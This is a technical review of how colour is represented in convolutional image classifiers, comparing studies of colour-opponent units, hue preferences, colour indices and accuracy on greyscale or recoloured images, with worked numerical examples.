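The share of colour-opponent units in the second retinal layer, the bottleneck, rose as the layer became narrower and approached 100 per cent when only one unit was left. The share fell in the next layer and rose again in the one after that. With all but the narrowest bottlenecks, up to half of the units were non-opponent for colour.

The figure of nearly 100 per cent comes from networks with a single unit in the bottleneck, so it is the share of networks in which that unit was opponent. In these networks, all the information about colour, light and shape that reaches the later layers has to pass through one number at each position. Harris and colleagues suggest that this restriction favours an efficient colour code. InceptionV1 and the other large classifiers have dozens of units in their early layers and face no such restriction, so the figure is a poor estimate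 for them.

Spatial opponency showed a similar pattern. With a narrow bottleneck, the vast majority of units in the second retinal layer were spatially opponent, and most units in the next layer were not. With a wide bottleneck, the layers had roughly equal shares of spatially opponent units. Almost every unit responded to some grating. Colour-opponent units were generally less common than spatially opponent ones, and most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent.

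Opponent units were unusually common in the second-to-last convolutional layer and unusually rare in the last. In the 2019 experiments, adding a layer shifted this pattern one layer deeper, which suggests that the prevalence of opponent units depends more on a layer's distance from the output than on its distance from the image. The third layers of a short network and a long one may therefore process colour differently, which limits comparisons between networks by layer number.

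### Preferred hues and the training colours

Before training, the colours that most excited or inhibited a unit clustered at the extremes of the red, green and blue channels. Harris and colleagues call this a quirk of the convolutional architecture, and simple arithmetic shows where it comes from. Let R, G and B be the sums of a linear unit's weights on the three channels. From red (0°) to yellow (60°), the red channel stays at 1, blue stays at 0 and green climbs from 0 to 1, so the response to a uniform patch, leaving out the constant, is

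r = R + G × hue / 60°

A linear unit's response changes along a straight line between neighbouring hues in the sequence red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta and back to red, so it always peaks at one of these six hues. If a unit's response peaks at an intermediate hue such as orange, there must be a non-linear step between the input and that response.

The arithmetic also determines the opposite colour. The channel values of two hues 180° apart add up to white, so the two responses always add up to R + G + B. If one of them is the highest on the circle, the other must be the lowest. For example, let R = −1, G = 2 and B = −0.5:

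| Hue | Response | Opposite hue | Response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 2 | magenta | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| cyan | 1.5 | red | −1 | 0.5 |
| yellow | 1 | blue | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Green excites the unit most, and magenta inhibits it most. Complementary pairs like this follow from linearity, so they do not show that training favoured complementary colours. Training did change how many units were tuned to each pair. Units tuned to green and magenta became more common, and units tuned to red, yellow, cyan and blue became less common.

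In networks with narrow bottlenecks, the bottleneck units' strongest responses were mostly to hues at the channel extremes, as they would be for linear units. Networks with wider bottlenecks also had units that responded most to hues between orange and red or between cyan and blue. The bottleneck layer's sensitivity to hue, measured as how quickly its combined response changed with hue, followed nearly straight lines in deep networks with narrow bottlenecks and complicated curves in shallow networks with wide ones. A narrow early layer therefore seems to promote a simple colour code, with more specialised hue preferences developing in later layers.

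To test whether preferred hues follow the training colours, the group trained new networks on images with every hue rotated by 90°. A red at 0° became a yellowish green at 90°, for instance, while greys stayed the same. The peak between orange and red moved by exactly 90°, to green. It should not have moved if the peaks came only from the architecture.

The more common peaks at green and magenta could not move by exactly 90°. Green lies at 120°, so its rotated position is 210°, midway between cyan and blue, where a linear unit cannot peak. Harris and colleagues report that the most common preferred colours moved to the channel extremes nearest the rotated positions. The training images thus influence which hues units respond to most, and the red, green and blue encoding limits the hues at which a linear unit can peak.

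As another control, the group trained networks on images encoded in CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Units that preferred orange-red or cyan-blue appeared again, even though the channel extremes were different, so these preferences come from the photographs. However, the rotation experiment changed only hue and left saturation and value in HSV unchanged, so it cannot show whether units also adapt to how vivid the training colours are.

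Colour opponency also develops only if colour is a consistent cue. When the group shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the training images at random, nearly all the colour-opponent units disappeared, but the spatially opponent ones remained. A lemon could then be yellow in one image and magenta or cyan in another, so its colour no longer helped to identify it. Networks trained on the shuffled images were generally less accurate than those trained on normal colour images, and some were less accurate than those trained on greyscale images.

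### Different training sets

Harris and colleagues repeated the bottleneck experiment with three other image sets. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, for which colour is of little use. ImageNet and Intel's set of natural scenes provided larger images, 128 pixels on a side.

| Training set | Categories | Colour opponency in the bottleneck layer | Layers after the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
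| CIFAR-10 | 10 | nearly 100% at a width of one | falls in the next layer, then returns |
| SVHN | 10 | low, with a slight rise at narrow widths | about 20% spatially opponent at any width |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | rises at narrow widths, but lower overall than for CIFAR-10 | the CIFAR-10 pattern appears only in part, at the narrowest widths |
| Intel scenes | 6 | much higher than for ImageNet | nearly the same in both layers, except at a width of one |

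The networks trained on ImageNet had a lower share of opponent units than those trained on the Intel scenes, but the difference is hard to interpret. The small networks classified only 5 to 20 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the largest networks classified up to 80 per cent of the Intel scenes correctly. The lower share could result from ImageNet's thousand categories, the poor fit or the photographs themselves. AlexNet fits ImageNet far better, and about half of its first-layer kernels respond mainly to colour, so ImageNet photographs alone do not prevent colour units from forming. However, that count is based on the kernels' weights and is not directly comparable with a percentage of opponent units.

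The networks trained on SVHN reached over 90 per cent accuracy with few colour-opponent units but many spatially opponent ones in the bottleneck layer. A network can evidently learn its task well without developing much colour opponency, if colour opponency does little to improve performance on that task.

Another experiment suggests that colour and spatial processing depend on each other. The group cut the training images into squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys large shapes but keeps every pixel's colour. Spatial opponency in the second retinal layer fell moderately, as expected, but colour opponency fell just as much. Colour-opponent units seem to be less useful to a network when the colours no longer belong to intact objects.

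### Edges where colour and luminance change together

The plain patches and grey gratings in these tests never combine a colour edge with a luminance edge. In photographs the two often coincide, because neighbouring objects usually differ in both colour and luminance. Bun and Horwitz (2023), in *Color and luminance processing in V1 complex cells and artificial neural networks*, examined how units in the second convolutional layer of object-recognition networks respond to both cues.

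They concentrated on units whose response to a grating stays the same when its stripes shift sideways. A shift of half a cycle swaps the light and dark stripes, so such a unit detects an edge whichever side is lighter, and a stripe whether it is light or dark. "Complex" cells in V1 have the same property. Some units responded to a non-linear combination of colour and luminance, others to luminance alone, and very few to colour alone. Bun and Horwitz found a similar distribution among complex cells in a review of published recordings.

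One way to see why a combination could be useful is to multiply the sizes of the two steps at an edge:

response = |colour step| × |luminance step|

A shadow on a wall might have a luminance step of 0.6 and a colour step of 0, which gives a response of 0. The border between a red berry and a green leaf might have a colour step of 0.4 and a luminance step of 0.3, which gives 0.12. If the light changes and the berry becomes darker than the leaf, the luminance step becomes −0.3 and the response is still 0.12. This illustrative formula is consistent with Bun and Horwitz's suggestion that these units help to identify object boundaries because their responses depend less on which side of an edge the lighting makes brighter.

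Olah and colleagues found colour-contrast units in conv2d1 of InceptionV1. The units' weights suggest sensitivity to colour contrast but do not rule out an additional response to luminance. A grating whose stripes differ in hue but have equal luminance would separate the two. If Bun and Horwitz's finding that few units are tuned to colour alone extends to InceptionV1, many of these units should also respond to light–dark gratings.

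### Bars in eight colours

Fu tested whether bars, traditionally used to find a cell's receptive field, also work for this purpose in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. The black-and-white set had 33,984 bars, with four lengths, three proportions, eight orientations and two contrasts (white on black and black on white). Each of the 192 combinations appeared at an average of 177 positions. The coloured set had 135,936 bars in black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta, all on grey.

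Small bars lose their shape in receptive fields of 21 pixels or less, so Fu excluded AlexNet's first layer, the first four layers of VGG16 and the first two of ResNet18. The experiment therefore does not cover the layers in which colour filters are easiest to identify from their weights.

For each unit, Fu selected the bars that produced at least half of the unit's maximum bar response, then added them together, weighted by response, to map the area to which the unit was sensitive. Fu compared this map with a reference map, computed by taking the 100 natural image patches that excited the unit most and tracing the response back to the pixels that increased it. To check the reference maps, Fu made a second kind by covering parts of the patches with random noise and measuring how much the response changed. The two kinds of reference map agreed almost perfectly.

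Black-and-white patterns can mislead about where a unit is most sensitive. Conv3-50, a unit in AlexNet's third layer, responds strongly to a magenta spot near the centre of its receptive field, but the map made with black-and-white bars put its most sensitive area on the right. Most of the coloured bars that excited the unit were magenta, and the map made with coloured bars showed the correct area, though possibly too small.

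A linear unit with weights of +1 on red, −2 on green and +1 on blue reproduces the problem. In Fu's coding, a white bar has the value +1 in all three channels and a black bar −1, so the unit's response to either is zero. A magenta bar has the values +1, −1 and +1, so the response is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If most of a unit's input cancels in this way, black-and-white bars reveal only the weaker remaining input, which may come from another part of the receptive field.

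In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the black-and-white maps and the reference maps agreed well for excitation (r = 0.81). The agreement declined in deeper layers of AlexNet and VGG16. Maps made with coloured bars showed a similar decline, so using colour did not solve the problem in general. In ResNet18, the agreement rose and fell from layer to layer, perhaps because of the connections that add each block's input to its output.

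Weak responses to bars are part of the explanation. Fu divided each unit's response to its best bar by its average response to its ten best natural patches. For black-and-white bars in AlexNet, the ratio was mostly below 0.5. Coloured bars raised the ratio for a few units, but no AlexNet unit responded more strongly to any bar than to its best natural patch.

Fu's search for the best photograph patch covered about 60 times as many candidates as the search over coloured bars. AlexNet's third layer has a 13 × 13 grid of positions for each photograph, so 50,000 photographs gave about 8 million patches. A maximum taken over more candidates tends to be higher, so the larger search may explain part of the gap. Still, the result was consistent across units, which supports Fu's conclusion that many of them need a combination of colour, texture and shape.

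In every layer of AlexNet that Fu tested, some units responded much more to their best coloured bar than to their best black-and-white bar, while others responded about equally to both. The first layer's division between colour-responsive and colour-indifferent units therefore also appears in later layers. The comparison probably understates the effect of colour, because a white bar on black differs from its background by 2 in every channel and a coloured bar on grey by only 1. Fu suggests that the grey background explains why the colour-indifferent units responded slightly less to coloured bars.

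### How vivid the bars were

Fu rescaled the photographs so that each channel had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gave the bars values of +1 and −1 on that scale. These values are well short of the limits of a display, so the bars' colours were less extreme than names such as "red" and "magenta" suggest.

The usual averages for ImageNet are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the usual standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Fu calculated the scaling from 50,000 ImageNet pictures, so the exact figures may differ slightly, but these values give a good idea of the colours:

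| Bar | Value on the rescaled channels | Approximate ordinary pixel | Full-strength colour on the rescaled channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1, −1, −1 | 182, 59, 46 | 2.2, −2.0, −1.8 |
| magenta | 1, −1, 1 | 182, 59, 161 | 2.2, −2.0, 2.6 |
| white | 1, 1, 1 | 182, 173, 161 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 |
| black | −1, −1, −1 | 65, 59, 46 | −2.1, −2.0, −1.8 |

The "red" bar is a brick red with an HSV saturation of about 0.75. Its largest and smallest channel values differ by 0.53, compared with 1 for pure red. The "white" bar is light grey and the "black" bar is dark grey, both with a slight tint.

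A natural patch may contain pixels twice as far from the average as those in any bar. If a unit's response were proportional to contrast, showing bars at full strength would double the response, so a unit that reached 0.45 of its response to natural patches would reach 0.9. Responses in later layers may not be proportional to contrast. Fu's results therefore do not establish whether full saturation would excite these units more or less, or how much of their stronger response to natural patches comes from stronger colours. Showing each unit its best bar at several strengths, from grey to the limit of the display, could settle this.

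### The colour rotation index

Fu also measured colour sensitivity with photographs instead of bars. The red, green and blue channels of an image can be arranged in six orders, including the original. Fu took 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, showed each one in all six versions, and calculated a colour rotation index (CRI) for every unit:

CRI = (average standard deviation across the six versions of an image) / (standard deviation across the 1,000 original images)

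If a unit's response typically varies by 0.6 when the channels are rearranged and by 1.2 from one photograph to another, its CRI is 0.5. A CRI of 0 means that rearranging the channels does not change the unit's response.

The index measures sensitivity to hue more than sensitivity to colour in general. Rearranging the channels of the brownish orange pixel from earlier (200, 100, 50) moves its hue from 20° to 100°, 140°, 220°, 260° or 340°. The largest and smallest numbers remain 200 and 50, so HSV saturation and value do not change. Four simple units respond to the six versions of a uniform image of this colour as follows:

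| What the unit measures | Responses to the six versions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| red channel only | 200, 200, 100, 100, 50, 50 | 62 |
| luminance, by the usual grey formula | from 82 to 153 | 26 |
| plain sum of the three channels | 350 each time | 0 |
| sum of all six colour differences | 300 each time | 0 |

The last unit in the table does not respond to grey, so it depends completely on colour, but its CRI is zero because it has no preferred hue. The simplified black-and-white detector described earlier also has a CRI of zero despite depending on colour, because colour of any hue switches it off. Conversely, the luminance unit has a CRI above zero although it measures only an amount of light.

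Among the AlexNet units that Fu illustrates, those with a low CRI generally preferred particular patterns, often in grey, while those with a high CRI preferred particular colours regardless of shape. Units with a higher CRI tended to respond more to coloured bars than to black-and-white ones, but the correlation was moderate. CRI did not predict how well black-and-white bars could map a unit. A strong colour preference can spoil such a map, as it did for Conv3-50, but across the network many units with little sensitivity to hue were just as hard to map.

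## Responses to photographs with their colours removed or changed

Photographs contain shapes and textures that discs and bars lack, so they can excite units in middle and late layers that hardly respond to simple patterns. An experimenter can remove or change the colours in a photograph, keep everything else the same, and record how each unit's response changes. Fu's colour rotation index is one measure of this kind. Other groups have compared photographs with grey copies, analysed the patches that excite a unit most, or recoloured those patches one area at a time. They disagree on how many units are colour-sensitive and whether this sensitivity declines with depth, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured it.

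### Colour photographs and their grey copies

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, studied VGG-19 and AlexNet. They describe VGG-19 in detail and report analogous conclusions for AlexNet. For each convolutional unit, they averaged the response over all positions in the image, which gave one number per photograph, and then calculated

colour sensitivity = mean response to the colour photographs − mean response to their grey copies

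A unit that averages 2.0 over the colour photographs and 1.4 over the grey copies has a sensitivity of 0.6. The value is negative if colour tends to lower the response. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, the values clustered around zero, so most units responded about equally to both sets of images.

The group classed a unit as colour-sensitive if its index exceeded twice the standard deviation for its layer, in either direction. About 7.1 per cent of the units in each layer met this threshold, with small variations.

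This steady proportion is weak evidence of how colour sensitivity changes with depth, because the cut-off depends on each layer's standard deviation. In a normal distribution centred on zero, about 4.6 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, whatever its width. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one layer, the cut-off is 1.0. If every unit in another layer were a tenth as sensitive, the standard deviation would be 0.05 and the cut-off 0.1, so the same share of units would pass.

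The difference between 7.1 and 4.6 per cent suggests that the layers contain more extreme units than a normal distribution would. In VGG-19's first layer, which has 64 units, the difference is fewer than two units.

The threshold also limits how many units can count as colour-sensitive. In any distribution, at most a quarter of the values can lie two or more standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is close to zero, this method can't classify 40 per cent of a layer as colour-sensitive, even if every unit depends on colour.

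Average sensitivity is more informative about depth, and Engilberge and colleagues found that it fell from early to deep layers. But the index is in raw response units, so it also falls if a layer's responses are generally smaller. Averaging over positions also favours early layers. For a photograph 224 pixels on a side, VGG-19's last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. If a unit there has a response of 10 at one position and loses it entirely in the grey copy, its average falls by only 0.05. An early unit whose response falls by 0.1 at every position would count as about twice as sensitive.

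A further weakness is that rises and falls in the response cancel. Take a unit that simply reads the red channel, and show it equal numbers of pure red and pure green images, converted to grey with the usual formula:

| Image | Response in colour | Response in grey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 255 | 76 | +179 |
| green | 0 | 150 | −150 |

The index is the average of the two differences, 14.5. It is small because the differences have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Averaging the absolute difference for each photograph would have avoided this and given 164.5, the average size of the change in response when colour is removed.

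The choice of photographs probably made the cancellation worse. The group used about 3,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 categories, and about 15,000 ImageNet photographs from 15 matching categories. Flachot objects that categories such as aeroplane and sheep have no typical colour, which may explain the low count. For example, a unit that prefers red might respond more to a red car in colour than in grey, and less to a green one.

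### A sweep of uniform hues

Engilberge and colleagues next tested the colour-sensitive units for hue preferences. They used 100 uniform images, each a single hue at full HSV saturation and value, and counted the peaks in each unit's response curve. Most units had one or two peaks, even in deep layers. Engilberge and colleagues emphasise this simplicity, but Flachot, in summarising the study, emphasises that the curves became more complex with depth.

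One unit in the last convolutional layer responded most strongly to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were all of buses. Another unit, in the fourth block, responded to almost every hue except one. A unit in a layer after the convolutional layers had response peaks at both red and green.

The number of peaks is an imperfect measure of complexity. A unit that adds the three channels is not selective for hue, but its curve has three peaks, at yellow, cyan and magenta, where two channels are at full strength. A first-layer unit with weights of +1 on red, −1 on green and −1 on blue has a single peak, at red.

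Some colour-sensitive units did not respond to any of the uniform images. Engilberge and colleagues suggest that the images lacked the necessary shapes and textures. Flachot points out that they also lacked colour contrast, so a colour-edge detector would hardly respond. Results from these images cannot separate the two explanations, and they provide no evidence about vividness because every image had the same saturation.

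### Average patches in VGG-M

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. They inferred a unit's colour selectivity from the images it responded to most, without altering those images.

For each unit, they collected up to 100 patches that produced at least 70 per cent of its maximum response. They averaged the patches pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those that produced stronger responses, and called the result the unit's "neuron feature". The average is a recognisable picture if the patches have similar shapes and colours, and a greyish blur if they differ.

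The group then used principal component analysis to find the main direction in which colours vary across the average patch. Pixels on which the original patches agreed counted for more. The colour selectivity index is

index = θ / 90°

where θ is the angle between that direction and the axis from black to white. An index of 0 means that the patch varies only in lightness, and an index of 1 means that it varies only in colour. Four simple cases show the scale, assuming the usual opponent colour space, which rotates the red, green and blue axes without stretching them:

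| Colours in the average patch | Direction (R, G, B) | Angle | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| black to white | (1, 1, 1) | 0° | 0 |
| black to yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 35° | 0.39 |
| black to red | (1, 0, 0) | 55° | 0.61 |
| red to green | (1, −1, 0) | 90° | 1 |

The index is better suited to colour borders than to plain areas of colour. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average colour first. If Rafegas and colleagues did this, a patch that runs from (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) would have an index of 0 even though it is yellow throughout, because all three channels rise by the same amount.

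Rafegas and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with 30 per cent in the second and around 20 per cent in the deeper layers. They obtained similar results with two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S. Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, had reported a decline from early to deeper layers with an earlier index.

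The average of 32 per cent that Flachot cites comes from Rafegas and Vanrell's 2018 paper, also on VGG-M. The 2017 shares average about 26 per cent if each layer counts equally and about 22 per cent if each unit does. The second average is lower because the first two layers have only 96 and 256 units, while the other three have 512 each. The 2018 figure therefore probably reflects a different index or cut-off.

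### From opponent pairs to single hues

The patches also suggest that the kind of colour selectivity changes with depth. Flachot, Rafegas and Vanrell (2018) found that opponent colours were prevalent in early layers, while units in higher layers tended to respond to single hues. Rafegas and Vanrell reached a similar view in *Color Representation in CNNs* (2017), using ImageNet photographs and synthetic versions of them. They describe pairs of opponent colours representing edges in the early stages, and a wider range of hues representing single-colour regions beyond the first layer. In deeper layers, colour becomes entangled with shape, as in a unit for a blue sky surrounding an object.

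As Harris and colleagues objected, patches in two opposite hues do not prove that a unit is opponent. In deeper layers, patches that share a single hue may not show that a unit uses colour at all. Rafegas and colleagues found that units became more specific to particular categories with depth. In the fifth layer, the strongest patches for more than half of the units came from fewer than 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If the objects in those categories have typical colours, the patches will share a hue whether or not the unit uses colour.

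Flachot objects more generally that the method assumes a unit's colour preferences are those of its average patch, so any colour bias in the photographs can appear as a property of the unit. For example, a unit that responds to the texture of grass, regardless of colour, will have a green average patch because most grass in photographs is green. Rafegas and colleagues themselves report that the units' preferred colours coincide with the colour biases of ImageNet. Training may have adapted the units to those biases, or the patches may merely reflect them. Showing each unit grey copies of its patches would help distinguish these explanations.

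Averaging a unit's patches can also hide its response to colour. Suppose a unit detects red–green borders whichever colour is on the left, as the colour-contrast units in InceptionV1's conv2d1 do. If half of its patches have red on the left and half have green, both sides of the average are the same dull yellow, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The average then has no border to show that the unit responds to colour contrast.

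### Why the counts disagree

The two groups' photographs did differ, as Flachot points out: Rafegas and Vanrell used a representative selection from ImageNet, which has many categories with typical colours, such as lemon, banana and zucchini. But the two indices would produce different counts even with the same photographs, as four idealised units show:

| Unit | Colour-minus-grey index | Average-patch index |
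|---|---|---|
| adds all six colour differences, so any vivid colour excites it | high | low, because patches of many hues average to grey |
| red on the left raises its response, green on the left lowers it | near 0 if both arrangements are equally common | near 1 |
| grass texture, regardless of colour | 0 | about 0.4 if the patch runs from black to leaf green |
| black-and-white detector | strongly negative, so it passes the cut | near 0 |

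Engilberge's index measures only a unit's average dependence on colour. The average-patch index of Rafegas and colleagues describes the colours in the images that activate a unit most strongly. Neither measures colour contrast, although the average-patch index will be high for a unit that always responds most strongly to the same arrangement of two colours.

The thresholds also differ. Engilberge's threshold adjusts to each layer and necessarily keeps the count low, whereas a fixed threshold on the average-patch index could classify any share of a layer as colour-selective. The figures of 7.1 and 32 per cent therefore can't be lower and upper estimates of the same quantity.

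### Recolouring one area at a time

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, combined the advantages of both approaches. They used patches that excited each unit strongly, but changed the colours to find out which ones mattered. They tested the convolutional layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 in four steps:

1. For each unit, they found the patch that produced the largest response among the 1.2 million ImageNet training images.
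2. They divided the patch into segments with k-means clustering, which groups pixels of similar colour. An orange on a branch might give one segment for the fruit and another for the leaves.
3. They changed the hue and chroma of one segment at a time while preserving the patch's pattern of light and dark.
4. They recorded the unit's response to each version.

Each unit's input therefore always contained its preferred shape, but the colours could differ from those in the original photograph. In the grass example, recolouring the patch would not change the unit's response, which would show that the unit does not depend on green.

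Of these studies, this experiment most directly tests whether units favour saturated colours. Flachot reports that a segment in the wrong hue was likely to produce a lower response than the same segment in grey. Evidently, the effect of increasing chroma depends on the hue, and the units have no general preference for vivid colours.

An idealised opponent unit behaves in a similar way. Let θ be the angle between a colour's hue and the unit's preferred hue, and let the response be

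r = 1 + chroma × cos θ

| Segment | Response at chroma 0.5 | Response at chroma 1 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 1 |
| preferred hue | 1.5 | 2 |
| hue 60° away | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| hue 90° away | 1 | 1 |
| opposite hue | 0.5 | 0 |

Increasing chroma raises the response to hues within 90° of the preferred hue and lowers the response to hues further away. This is consistent with the finding that grey tends to produce a larger response than a wrong hue. That finding does not establish whether the response to the preferred hue keeps rising with chroma up to the display's limit or levels off earlier.

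That limit also depends on the patch, because a bright area can't be a strong blue. If the average of the three channels stays at 0.8, the strongest blue is (0.7, 0.7, 1), with a gap of 0.3 between the largest and smallest channel, while the strongest yellow is (1, 1, 0.4), with a gap of 0.6. A test that preserves lightness therefore covers a wider range of chroma for some combinations of hue and lightness than for others.

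Flachot concludes that units are mainly sensitive to changes in hue rather than chroma. Part of this difference in sensitivity may be due to the size of the changes. In a colour plane with grey at the centre, fully desaturating a colour of chroma c moves it a distance of c. Rotating its hue by an angle φ moves it 2c × sin(φ/2), which equals c at 60° and 2c at 180°. Comparing hue and chroma changes of equal size would show more clearly whether units are especially sensitive to hue.

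The choice of patches also affects the results. Each patch was the best of a very large number, so its colours were probably already close to the unit's preference, and most changes would lower the response. The method works well for finding which colours a unit's response depends on in its preferred shape, but it cannot reveal a different colour preference the unit may have for another shape.

### Colour edges and several preferred hues

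The segments were recoloured separately, so the experiment could also detect units that prefer different hues in different parts of their receptive field. Flachot found many of these double-opponent units in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth convolutional layer of the VGG networks, but most colour units in the first layer of the VGG networks preferred a single hue across their receptive field.

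Flachot suggests that the width of the receptive field determines where double opponency appears, and that it appears at around 10 pixels. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, which is enough to compare two coloured areas. The first filters of the VGG networks are only 3 pixels wide, so they compare only immediate neighbours, and it takes four layers for the receptive field to reach 14 pixels. Layer number is therefore a poor guide to where colour-contrast detectors should appear.

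In deeper layers, some units preferred up to three hues, each in its own segment. Others responded to two hues in the same segment, and the secondary hue was usually roughly opposite the main one. A unit that responds to both orange and blue in the same place doesn't fit the idealised formula, which gives opposite hues opposite effects. Adding the rectified outputs of an orange unit and a blue unit would produce such a response, just as adding those of two edge units with opposite polarities produces a response to edges of either polarity.

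### The drift towards blue and orange

Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that, in all three networks, units in the early layers preferred a wide range of hues. The range narrowed with depth, and in the late layers most preferred hues fell along an axis from blue to orange.

The order is nearly the reverse of what physiologists have found in macaques. Cells in the thalamus favour two colour directions, cells in V1 have more varied preferences, and cells in the next visual area, V2, favour no particular direction.

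The drift may come from the colours of the objects in the photographs. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract, reports that object colours in several image databases were overwhelmingly orangish. Distinguishing orange surfaces from others, including blue backgrounds such as sky, could help late units identify objects. A version of the hue-rotation experiment by Harris and colleagues could test this in a large network. If the colours in the photographs cause the drift, training on images with rotated hues should move the axis.

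The same abstract describes a test of whether networks represent hue more finely than chroma. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal responses, to estimate the smallest colour differences detectable from those responses. The asymmetry between hue and chroma was similar to that in humans. In the human experiments, however, hue had an advantage for orangish colours but not purplish ones, so the result may not hold for all hues.

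### Three accounts of depth

Flachot and Gegenfurtner found a peak in colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of all three networks, whether that was the fifth, thirteenth or sixteenth. Engilberge and colleagues found that average sensitivity declined with depth, and Rafegas and colleagues found that the share of colour-selective units fell from 40 to about 20 per cent.

Differences in the stimuli explain much of the conflict with Engilberge's results. A late unit may respond only to yellow buses, which are absent from most photographs, so removing colour from the whole collection hardly changes its average response. Recolouring the image patch that activates the unit most strongly can change its response a great deal. The two results are compatible if late units respond rarely but depend strongly on colour when they do.

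Rafegas and colleagues measured the number of selective units, which can fall while the remaining ones become more sensitive. Their averaging may also miss more units in deep layers, because it blurs objects, which vary more in shape and position than simple edges do. None of the three studies supports a simple claim that colour sensitivity rises or falls throughout a network. They agree better on the early layers, where both groups that examined best patches found many colour units.

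### Accuracy after recolouring

Flachot and Gegenfurtner also tested whether the recoloured images were harder to classify. The networks were most accurate when the images had the colours to which the units responded most. When the hue changed, the networks made more errors on images that strongly excited colour-sensitive units, as one would expect if those units contribute to recognition.

Classification accuracy was lowest when hues were shifted by about 90°, and was lower than for grey versions of the same images. Human observers also take longer to recognise scenes in the wrong colours than in black and white. Removing colour takes away a clue, whereas a wrong hue may activate units that favour another category, for instance by making a lemon green like a lime.

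A 90° rotation is worse than a 180° rotation, although it is a smaller change. The unit responses suggest a possible reason. Many late units prefer hues near the blue–orange axis, and some respond to opposite hues in the same place. A 180° rotation turns orange into blue, which may still excite such units, but a 90° rotation moves the colour off the axis. Flachot's results don't test this explanation directly.

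Measurements of greyscale accuracy give a simpler view of how much classifiers depend on colour:

| Network | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in grey | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M (Rafegas and colleagues) | 72.5% | 48.9% | 67% |
| ResNet-34 (Kihara and colleagues) | 73.9% | 62.4% | 84% |
| ResNet-34 with an event-camera teacher (Kihara and colleagues) | 69.7% | 64.6% | 93% |

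The VGG-M figures come from a subset of ImageNet images, and the ResNet-34 figures from the ImageNet validation set. The networks were also trained differently, so the table does not prove that newer architectures depend less on colour.

The ResNet-34 figures come from *The Shape of Events*, in which Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) studied how training on event-camera data affects a classifier. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel but no colour. They trained one network on ImageNet photographs in the usual way, and another on the same photographs while also rewarding it for matching the predictions of a "teacher" network. The teacher had learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor.

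The teacher made the second network less accurate on colour photographs but more accurate on grey ones, and steadier in accuracy when Kihara and colleagues rotated the hues. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply at certain angles, which agrees with Flachot's finding that a wrong hue can do more harm than no colour. In a control experiment, teachers trained without colour did not reproduce the event-trained networks' resistance to small adversarial changes, so the removal of colour alone does not explain that resistance.

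The weights of the first layer did not predict this robustness well. Kihara and colleagues measured the correlations between the red, green and blue weights in each filter. The network in the last row of the table had correlations close to the ordinary network's, although it lost less than half as much accuracy on grey photographs. Only a version trained entirely on the teacher's predictions had much higher correlations, and its accuracy in colour was just 53.5 per cent. A network can evidently keep its colour filters and still rely less on colour in its final classifications.

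### What a loss of accuracy measures

How far accuracy falls when a photograph's colours are altered depends on both how much the network relies on colour and how much useful information the alteration removes. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for tests that blur or distort images in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Converting images to grey changes comparatively little besides colour. In their test on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, it left two measures of texture and two of shape at more than 99 per cent of their original values, while blurring reduced the texture measures to between 30 and 39 per cent.

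A loss of accuracy on grey photographs is therefore unlikely to result from damage to edges or fine detail. The loss still doesn't measure how useful colour is for the task, because a network trained on colour photographs hasn't been trained to classify without colour. Comparing it with a second network trained on grey photographs would measure that more directly.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) used both greyscale conversion and channel shuffling, the alteration on which Fu's colour rotation index is based. Shuffling usually changes a pixel's hue, so it tests the effect of misleading colours rather than missing ones. If wrong hues are more harmful than grey, as Flachot found, the two methods will give different estimates of how much a network relies on colour.

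Some researchers measure how much removing colour changes a network's internal representations instead of its accuracy. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared colour and grey versions of images in CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP represents each image as a vector, or list of numbers. The cosine similarity between the colour and grey vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged about 0.90 for a collection of AI-generated images and 0.89 for a collection of human-made ones.

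The study treats this as a small displacement. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 26°, which is small only if the angle between unrelated images is much larger. The angle is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a small shift can change the predicted category of an image near a boundary, while a large shift may not change the prediction for an image far from any boundary.

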